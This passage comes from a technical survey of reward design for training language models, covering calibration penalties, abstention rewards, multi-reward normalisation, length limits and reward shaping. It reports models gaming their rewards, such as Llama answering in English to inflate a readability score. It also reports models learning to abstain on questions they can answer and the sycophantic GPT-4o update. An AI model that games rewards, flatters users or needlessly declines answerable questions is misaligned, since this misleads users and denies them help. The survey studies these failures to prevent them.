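| HotpotQA, with squared penalty | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% / 0.26 | 52.5% / 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with squared penalty | 72.7% / 0.10 | 50.9% / 0.25 |

The model's stated confidence matched its accuracy much more closely after training, with little loss of accuracy, although calibration errors on other tasks remained large. A low calibration error doesn't mean that the model states higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a calibration error of zero and a mean squared error of about 0.235. The trained model's mean squared error was 0.21, only modestly better.

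Changing the reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the prompt reduced the calibration error of the model rewarded only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict whether answers were correct matched the new method's calibration error and had a slightly lower squared error, but it required a second large model.

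Damani and colleagues also tried the squared penalty without a correctness reward, starting from the model already trained for accuracy, and accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the penalty only to the tokens that analysed and stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also trains confidence separately from reasoning, so that the confidence score does not directly reward the model for answering badly.

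### When the unsafe penalties caused failures

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic penalty in a guessing game with five possible outcomes. The model saw up to five random draws and was asked to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and scored 0%, compared with 34.4% with the squared penalty. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version didn't fall into this behavior and scored 59.5%.

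Tan and colleagues found the failure on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a similar version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Penalty added to correctness | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared, doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
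| Logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The unsafe penalties did proportionally more damage on harder questions, as the calculation predicts. Both reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but did little harm on the original HotpotQA, which has no paragraphs missing. An unsafe penalty can therefore pass a test on questions the model usually answers correctly.

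Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. One reward that combines features of the squared and logarithmic scores meets all of Tan and colleagues' conditions, but training with it produced 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% when training rewarded correctness alone.

### What the theorem assumes

In the theorem, $p$ is the chance that the checker accepts an answer. Suppose a model is correct 40% of the time, and the checker accepts all of its correct answers and a quarter of its wrong ones. The model then earns most by stating a confidence of 0.55, which is its chance of passing the check, even though its chance of being correct is only 0.40. It may also learn to prefer wrong answers that are likely to pass. Damani and colleagues used only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors by the checker could destabilise training.

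The theorem also assumes that the answers it compares already have honest confidence, which may not be true during training. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. One with a 55% chance and an honest confidence of 0.55 has an expected reward of about 0.30, so the update can favour the less accurate answer until the model corrects its confidence.

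A model that always states zero confidence earns 0 whether its answer is right or wrong. For this reason, *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) recommends a correctness weight above 1 and uses 2 in its experiments.

Finally, the result applies to each question separately, whereas a real model may have to give up accuracy on some questions to improve on others. A policy that is correct half the time on every question, and states that confidence, gets an average reward of 0.25. One that is always correct on 40% of questions, always wrong on the rest and honest about which is which gets 0.40, despite its lower accuracy. The possible loss of accuracy is limited, because a policy with the best achievable accuracy, $p^*$, can get $p^{*2}$ by always stating $p^*$ as its confidence, and no policy can get an average reward above its accuracy. The policy with the highest reward must therefore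 have an accuracy of at least $p^{*2}$, or 0.81 when $p^*$ is 0.9.

### Rewards for abstaining

Many developers reward abstention directly, often with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that this fixed reward made models abstain too much. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and compared the fixed reward with a correctness-only reward and their own method, KARL. The last column shows the average reward each policy would earn under the fixed scheme.

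| Training reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 0.13 |
| Fixed 1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.23 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.26 |

The fixed reward makes abstaining worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct is below 0.5, so it encouraged much of the extra caution. But KARL's policy answered more questions and would also score higher under the fixed reward, so at least some of the abstention was a failure of training.

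The researchers trace that failure to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Such groups were common early in training. Abstaining always gets a positive advantage in them, so the model can start abstaining on questions it could learn to answer. Once it abstains on everything, all rewards are equal and learning stops. KARL rewards abstaining only when no response in the group is correct, and otherwise penalises it as heavily as a wrong answer, which can encourage guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of being correct and makes eight attempts, at least one succeeds 57% of the time, and any abstentions in that group are then penalised.

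Che and colleagues show that a model can also learn to abstain on questions it answers well. Suppose it is 95% accurate on 30% of questions and 20% accurate on the rest, and that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −3 and abstaining earns 0. Answering everything earns −1.3 on average, while answering only the easy questions and abstaining on the rest earns 0.24. If the same parameters control abstention on all questions, losses on the hard questions can make the model abstain on the easy ones too, which reduces its average reward to 0.

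Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering every question lost reward. On 500 easy test questions, the median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten updates, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still correct at least 94% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

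A KL penalty didn't prevent this, because its effect on the probability of answering shrinks along with the reward's as that probability nears zero. The average reward doesn't reveal the problem either, since it rises towards zero as the model stops giving answers that lose points. Che and colleagues advise developers to make the model answer every question in training, score its confidence, and withhold low-confidence answers only after deployment. In their tests, they read confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show how well this works when the model states its confidence in words.

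### Penalties that GRPO erases

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the required confidence $t$ in the prompt and penalizing a wrong answer by $t/(1-t)$. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this in training, but the model abstained about equally often whatever confidence the prompt required.

He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. As with length penalties, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the size of the penalty. Here the size matters only in groups that contain all three of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. Che and colleagues add that when a model seldom answers, the division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. The break-even confidence is then 0.5, even if the developers intended 0.9.

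He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, which had destabilised training. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 0.9 target.

This approach is closely related to the squared penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one costs $t$ and abstaining earns 0, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ exceeds $t$. Averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives

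$$\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = cq - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{c-(q-c)^2}{2},$$

which is half the RLCR reward. He and colleagues compared the two methods using the average reward over targets from 0 to 0.9. RLCR did better with the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.235 against 0.214, and their method did better with a 30-billion-parameter model, at 0.261 against 0.236.

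## Combining several rewards

When developers add several rewards together, each reward's influence on an update depends on both the weight they chose and how much its scores vary among the sampled responses. Normalising each reward separately removes the effect of this variation, but it can make a rare formatting error count for more than a correct answer.

### Why written weights mislead

Suppose the training reward is a weighted sum, and GRPO normalises the total. Let $w_i$ be the weight of reward $i$, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of its scores within the group, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the total. If $A_i$ is the advantage that a response would get from reward $i$ alone, its actual advantage is

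$$A = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\sigma_i}{\sigma}\,A_i.$$

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when a reward is combined with penalties, each written weight is multiplied by the spread of the reward or penalty it applies to. That spread changes from prompt to prompt and during training.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and tone has a weight of 0.5, and the tone score has a standard deviation of 0.2. On a problem the model solves half the time, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its influence is five times that of tone. On a problem it solves 95% of the time, the ratio is only about 2.2. If every sampled answer is correct, tone determines the whole update.

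Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the effect as a correlation. With the weights already included in the rewards, the correlation between reward $R_i$ and the advantage in a large group is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \operatorname{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}.$$

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 25}$, or about 5.10. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is then 1/5.10, or about 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10, or about 0.98. Training mostly follows the second reward, even though both have the same written weight.

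The result can be worse when rewards conflict. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.3, their covariance is −1.5 and the total has a standard deviation of about 4.80. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is then (1 − 1.5)/4.80, or about −0.10. Training therefore tends to make responses that score well on the first reward less likely, even though the developers included that reward to encourage them.

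Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change these correlations, because it changes every advantage in the group by the same factor.

### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score for how well a translation matches a reference. The other was jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. The jReadability scores varied more than the BLEURT scores, at least in the training curves shown for one model.

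The MO-GRPO method normalises each reward within the group and then adds them. Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, with the advantage. The table gives, in order, BLEURT, readability and the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

| Base model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division | MO-GRPO |
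|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability scores and lowered BLEURT scores on all three models. The most extreme case was Llama, which began to answer in simplified English instead of Japanese. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while MO-GRPO's Japanese translation of the same passage scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

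The judge's preferences support MO-GRPO, but they don't closely match the two rewards. On Qwen, the judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations 88.8% of the time, although neither score had changed by more than 0.01.

Even before normalisation, the summed reward favoured the wrong language, because the English answer's scores add up to 1.56 and the Japanese translation's to 1.09. If a group contained only these two responses, normalising each reward separately would give each response +1 on one reward and −1 on the other, so they would tie. Separate normalisation would therefore stop rewarding the English answer but wouldn't penalise it.

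A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, used a different readability score. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language reduced it to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. The penalty also raised the judge's preference for GRPO's translations over the original model's from 33.2% to 71.5%, so correcting the reward alone worked nearly as well as also switching to MO-GRPO, which reached 74.0% with the penalty.

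The researchers also saw no reward hacking in the Japanese task when they rescaled the rewards in advance, using fixed means and standard deviations estimated from earlier data. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, but warn that estimates from one dataset may not suit another.

When two rewards conflict strongly, giving them equal influence can keep training from improving either one much. In a test on general instructions, one reward model tended to give higher scores to long answers, while a second reward was higher for answers close to a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when both rewards matter equally, but acknowledge that equal weighting is unsuitable when one reward matters more than the other, as with safety and style, or when one is more reliable.

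### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, use the same separate normalisation for a different reason. GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with different rewards. Suppose training samples two responses and pays 1 for each of two requirements. If one response meets neither requirement and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in either case. (The paper gives ±0.71 because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

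Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) normalises the two rewards separately and adds the results. The advantages are then −1 and 1 when the better response meets one requirement, and −2 and 2 when it meets both. Finally, GDPO divides every advantage by the standard deviation across the training batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

The paper also describes three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Their totals are equal, so GRPO gives them all zero advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. With equal weights, GDPO also gives zero advantages, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, although the paper says the advantages would be non-zero. Zero advantages are reasonable if the developers value the two requirements equally.

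In the tool-calling experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to call external tools correctly and in a set format. They averaged results over five runs. Accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 39.2% to 40.9% on the 3-billion-parameter one. The share of correctly formatted calls rose from 76.3% to 80.7% on the smaller model and from 81.6% to 82.2% on the larger. On the smaller model, GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but formatted 0% of calls correctly. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which may explain why the format reward had so little influence.

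The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It also produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. On the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. But the length reward still lowered accuracy on AIME, the hardest benchmark, under both methods. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.7% there before training, 54.6% after GRPO and 56.9% after GDPO.

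For coding, the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for the share of tests its programs passed, and added a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn. Models trained with GDPO passed a larger share of tests than those trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers added a third reward for code that ran without errors, the two methods led to about the same share of tests passed, but GDPO led to fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on every benchmark.

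### Changing a weight or adding a gate

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights could make a model prioritize one reward over another. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses on AIME changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either method. It clearly rose only at 0.25. The model had learned the easier reward, length, almost regardless of its weight. For GRPO at least, this is partly because the length weight cancels when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, as noted earlier.

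They then gated the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. The table gives accuracy and the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.6% / 26.0% | 55.4% / 85.6% |
| GRPO, ungated | 94.1% / 0.5% | 50.2% / 2.1% |
| GDPO, ungated | 93.9% / 0.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 93.2% / 2.7% | 53.3% / 29.2% |
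| GDPO, gated | 93.9% / 1.4% | 57.7% / 12.3% |

With the gate, GDPO was more accurate on AIME than the original model and still eliminated most overlong responses. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect, with the share of long responses rising steadily as the weight was lowered from 1 to 0.25. These results agree with the earlier calculation that a gate protects accuracy most on hard problems.

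Verma reached a similar conclusion after four training runs with GDPO failed, and advised gating the additional rewards on correctness.

### When one format error outweighs a correct answer

Normalising each reward separately can distort priorities in a way that the plain sum doesn't. Suppose 15 of 16 responses follow the required format and one doesn't. The mean format score is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the response that breaks the format gets a format advantage of −0.9375/0.242, or about −3.87, while each of the others gets about 0.26.

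Suppose half of the 16 answers are correct, so correctness adds 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the response with the format error is correct, its total is 1 − 3.87 = −2.87. A wrong answer in the right format gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. The update therefore pushes the correct answer down almost four times as hard as each wrong answer in the right format. GDPO's final division over the batch doesn't change this ratio, because it scales all the totals by the same factor.

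If the developers had given format a weight of only 0.1, compared with 1 for correctness, GRPO would preserve that difference and give the correct but badly formatted answer an advantage of about 0.82. Separate normalisation removes the difference by giving both rewards the same spread, so the developers have to apply the weight again after normalising. In this example, the correct answer then has a negative advantage if the format weight is above about 0.26, and ranks below the wrong answers if it is above about 0.48.

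The choice between a plain sum and separate normalisation depends on whether the units of the rewards mean anything. A plain sum keeps one point of format worth the same number of points of correctness, but each reward's influence varies with its spread. Normalising each reward separately gives it a fixed influence in every group where its scores vary, but the relative value of a point of format and a point of correctness then changes from group to group. Developers who have chosen the points deliberately therefore have good reason to keep the sum, while separate normalisation makes more sense for learned scores with arbitrary scales.

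As format compliance improves, fewer groups contain an error, but the effect in those groups remains large. At 99.5% compliance, about 8% of groups of 16 contain at least one error. With continuous rewards, normalisation can similarly enlarge trivial differences in score. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) relies on a small constant in the denominator to prevent this, but the constant helps only when the spread of scores is not much larger than the constant itself.

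*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces standardised scores with ranks from −1 to 1, and gives tied responses the middle of the ranks they share. In the example, the format error gets −1 instead of −3.87, and the correct but badly formatted answer ties with the wrong answers, as it would if the developers had simply added two rewards of 1. For any right-or-wrong reward in a group of 16, the gap between passing and failing is 16/15 however the group divides, so the written weights keep their meaning. But for continuous scores, a difference of 0.001 can change a response's rank as much as a difference of 0.5.

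### Giving less weight to rewards the model already earns

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, keep the separate normalisation but reduce the weight of a reward as its average approaches the maximum. If $s_k$ is the average score on reward $k$ across the batch, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weight becomes

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ reduces the weight more sharply. If the batch averages in the format example are the same as the group's, $\gamma = 1$ gives format a weight of 0.0625 and correctness a weight of 0.5. The advantage of the correct but badly formatted answer is then 0.5 − 0.0625 × 3.87, or about 0.26, so it is positive again. It is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.65.

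Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correctness and length, using several random seeds for most methods. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 33.2% with GRPO, 42.6% with GDPO and 49.9% with their method at $\gamma = 0.75$. The original model scored 47.8%, but its responses were about two and a half times as long as those from their method. Their method's gain over the original model is about the size of the variation between seeds, while its gain over GDPO is much larger.

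The method doesn't guarantee that a reward stays high once its weight has fallen. In a separate comparison, its responses exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO's in 10 of 15 cases, though never more than 1.7% of the time. The formula also assumes that every reward can reach its maximum. A reward that can't rise above 0.4 on the training problems would keep a large weight indefinitely.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, go the other way and give more weight to rewards with more spread. They multiply each normalised reward by its own standard deviation, which undoes the separate normalisation. Within a group, the resulting advantages are exactly proportional to those from a plain weighted sum. The difference is in their size:

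$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}\,A_{\text{GRPO}}.$$

The fraction is 1 when all the rewards rise and fall together, and smaller when they conflict. DVAO therefore takes smaller steps on prompts where the rewards conflict, but it doesn't change which responses the update favours.

Their experiments also contain the worst result reported for GDPO. They trained two Qwen3 base models on correctness and length, with equal weights.

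| Method | 4 billion parameters: accuracy | Within length limit | 8 billion parameters: accuracy | Within length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Plain weighted sum | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Separate normalisation | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

GDPO reduced accuracy to about half its starting level or less, while keeping almost every response within the limit. Normalising each reward separately, without GDPO's division over the batch, did nearly as well as the plain sum, so separate normalisation alone can't explain the drop in accuracy. The division may have caused it, although Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without that step. A difference in implementation could also be responsible, or an unlucky run, since Jiang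 and colleagues report one trained model per method.

The ranking differs in other comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that GDPO improved accuracy on questions about images by an average of 2% over GRPO. In experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, DVAO scored 40.0%, below GDPO's 42.6%. A method that balanced rewards well in one paper may not do so with a developer's own models and rewards. All of these methods also combine the rewards into one update, so conflicting rewards can still interfere with one another, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out.

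### The GPT‑4o update

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how several changes can together cause a problem that none of them caused when tested separately. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses. It often tests changes to training separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates that model for release.

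This update included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal. It also found that user memory made the effects worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

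Adding several rewards can make a worse answer score highest even when adding any one of them would not. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main reward, but gains 0.4 points from each of three new rewards. With one or two of the new rewards, the honest answer still has the higher total. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. This example is not a reconstruction of OpenAI's training, since only one of the changes OpenAI describes was a reward.

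Before release, the model did well in user tests, but these relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

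The company completed the release on April 25. On April 27, after seeing how the model behaved, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. It said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. Developers can also test the combined rewards for interactions before a release.

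### Setting limits instead of weights

Developers often know what result they want but not which weight will produce it. For instance, they may want responses to average at most 2,000 tokens without knowing how many points to deduct per token. Constrained training lets them set the limit and adjusts the deduction automatically. The deduction per token, called a multiplier, rises while the average exceeds the limit and falls when it is within the limit.

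Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, apply this to length. For a budget of $B$ tokens, a response of $\ell$ tokens with task reward $r$ earns

$$r - \lambda\,\max\left(\frac{\ell - B}{B},\, 0\right).$$

After each batch, the program adds $\eta(\bar\ell/B - 1)$ to the multiplier $\lambda$ and keeps the result between zero and a ceiling. Here $\bar\ell$ is the batch's average length, $B$ is the length budget and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and an average of 2,500, $\lambda$ rises by $0.25\eta$. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.4 × (3,000/2,000 − 1) = 0.8. If the average stays below 2,000, $\lambda$ eventually falls to zero and only correctness counts.

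Responses within the budget incur no length penalty, so the model gains nothing by shortening them further. Liu, Zhao and colleagues first tried standard constrained optimisation, which rewards every token saved, and the model's responses became extremely short.

The multiplier's ceiling is $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum response length. For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 1. With the multiplier at 1, a correct answer of the maximum length earns 0, the same as a short wrong one, and any shorter correct answer earns more. The ceiling therefore prevents a wrong answer from outscoring a correct one, but a model could still give up a lot of accuracy for brevity if the multiplier stayed at the ceiling.

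They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and compared the results with those of a method that uses a fixed length penalty. The table gives average accuracy and token count on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.1% / 5,176 | 46.7% / 9,940 |
| Correctness only | 48.4% / 3,484 | 44.5% / 4,892 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% / 3,277 | 43.6% / 4,382 |
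| Adjustable multiplier | 50.3% / 2,462 | 44.6% / 2,914 |

The adjustable multiplier gave shorter and more accurate responses than the fixed penalty on both models. This is good evidence that a limit can work better than a fixed weight, although the comparison includes only one setting of the fixed penalty. *Leash* (2025) adjusts a length multiplier similarly and also reports that shortening responses didn't reduce accuracy.

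The test responses still exceeded the token budgets. On AIME, DeepScaleR averaged 3,976 tokens against a budget of 2,000, and DeepSeek averaged 5,140 against a budget of 1,500. Constrained training controls the average length on the training problems, and harder problems can need longer responses.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the accuracy lost by penalising only the tokens over the budget. In an idealised version of training, the method's accuracy is at most $B/L_{\max}$ below the best that any policy within the budget can achieve. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the bound allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points, so the experiments give much more reason than the theorem to expect a small loss.

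Girgis and colleagues apply several limits at once by giving each unwanted behaviour a maximum rate and its own multiplier. They tested this in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with each fault limited to 1% of episodes. When they combined the reward and penalties before GRPO's normalisation, the spread of each penalty distorted its multiplier, as it distorts ordinary weights. Normalising the terms separately and then applying the multipliers made training more stable. They also report better adherence to the limits in simulated driving and mathematical reasoning.

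Separate normalisation still makes each rare violation count heavily. If 1% of responses break a rule, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a violation, and the only violating response in a group gets a penalty of 3.87 times the multiplier. This does less harm than it would with a fixed weight, because the multiplier falls once violations are below the limit.

A limit that the model can't meet is more dangerous. In Girgis and colleagues' method, the weights on the reward and the penalties add up to 1. If one limit is impossible to meet, its multiplier keeps rising and takes weight away from the task reward. A ceiling like the one for length prevents this, but the limit remains unmet.

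Developers can also decide that no amount of other reward makes up for a serious fault. Song and colleagues trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients and had a judge check each conversation for unsafe conduct. Any conversation that failed received a fixed negative advantage, $-\lambda$, in place of its advantage from the other rewards. They say this always ranks a violation below a safe conversation. With their five ranked rewards, a safe conversation can have an advantage as low as −5, so the claim holds only if $\lambda$ is greater than 5.

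Limits and vetoes both need a way to detect the unwanted behaviour, which OpenAI's deployment tests lacked for sycophancy.

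## Limiting the loss when the best policy changes

Developers who reward tone or brevity usually want the best policy to change, so they need to know how much base reward they could lose. If the added term has weight $w$ and its total for a response can vary by at most $D$, the new best policy's base reward is at most $wD$ lower than the old one's. This bound is useful only when $wD$ is small compared with the base reward. Many learned scores are unbounded. In that case, developers can squash the score into a fixed range, keep the policy close to a reference model, or do both.

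### The range bound

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be a policy's average base reward and $J_F(\pi)$ its average total from the added term. Suppose $\pi_0$ is best under $R$ and $\pi_1$ is best under $R + wF$. Then $\pi_1$ earns at least as much combined reward as $\pi_0$:

$$J_R(\pi_1) + wJ_F(\pi_1) \ge J_R(\pi_0) + wJ_F(\pi_0).$$

Rearranging gives

$$J_R(\pi_0) - J_R(\pi_1) \le w\bigl(J_F(\pi_1) - J_F(\pi_0)\bigr) \le wD,$$

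because two averages of numbers within a range $D$ can't differ by more than $D$. The proof also works when the model can represent only some policies, as long as $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the best of those.

Adding a tone score between 0 and 1 once per response, with a weight of 0.1, can therefore lower the best policy's base reward by at most 0.1. If the base reward is 1 for a correct answer, that is a loss of at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. The loss can come very close to this limit. A policy that is always correct and scores 0 for tone gets a total reward of 1, while one that is correct 91% of the time and always scores 1 for tone gets 1.01. A tighter limit requires knowing more about the reward, for example that it has a correctness gate, which gives the accuracy floor calculated earlier.

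If the developers offer the same 0.1 shaping reward on each of 200 steps, the total can vary by 0.1 × 200 = 20. The base reward varies only between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no protection. A discount of 0.99 reduces the 20 to about 8.7, still far too much. Without discounting, the developers would have to limit the shaping reward to 0.0005 per step to bring the bound back to 0.1.

The bound for several terms together is the sum of their individual bounds. If a model trained on Magistral's reward always follows the format, the length penalty and the language bonus together could lower the best policy's accuracy by up to 0.2/0.9, or about 22 percentage points.

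Training may also fail to reach the best policy. If the trained policy's combined reward is $\varepsilon$ below the maximum, its loss can be as large as $wD + \varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ can be larger than $wD$, as it probably was with the small gated length penalty that Li and colleagues tested.

### Squashing a learned score

Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that most learned reward models have no maximum score, because their last layer can output any number. Developers who add such a score to a base reward don't know $D$, so they often clip or transform the score first.

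Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a transformation called Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares a response's score $r$ with the scores $r_1, \dots, r_M$ of $M$ reference responses to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma(r - r_m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The PAR reward always lies between 0 and 1. Under the usual model of preference data, $\sigma(r - r_m)$ is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to reference response $m$, so PAR is a predicted win rate. A response that scores the same as its reference gets 0.5. Raising its score by 3 points increases the reward to about 0.95, and another 3 points add less than 0.05. The policy therefore gains little from extremely high scores, which the researchers found least trustworthy. If developers add PAR to a base reward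 with weight $w$, the best policy can lose at most $w$.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues used PAR as the main reward, with a small KL penalty. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, and repeated the experiment on a second dataset. Their reward model agreed with the preference labels in about 70% of test pairs. The table gives results for the UltraFeedback models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's. Each figure is the trained model's win rate, adjusted for response length.

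| Treatment of the score | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

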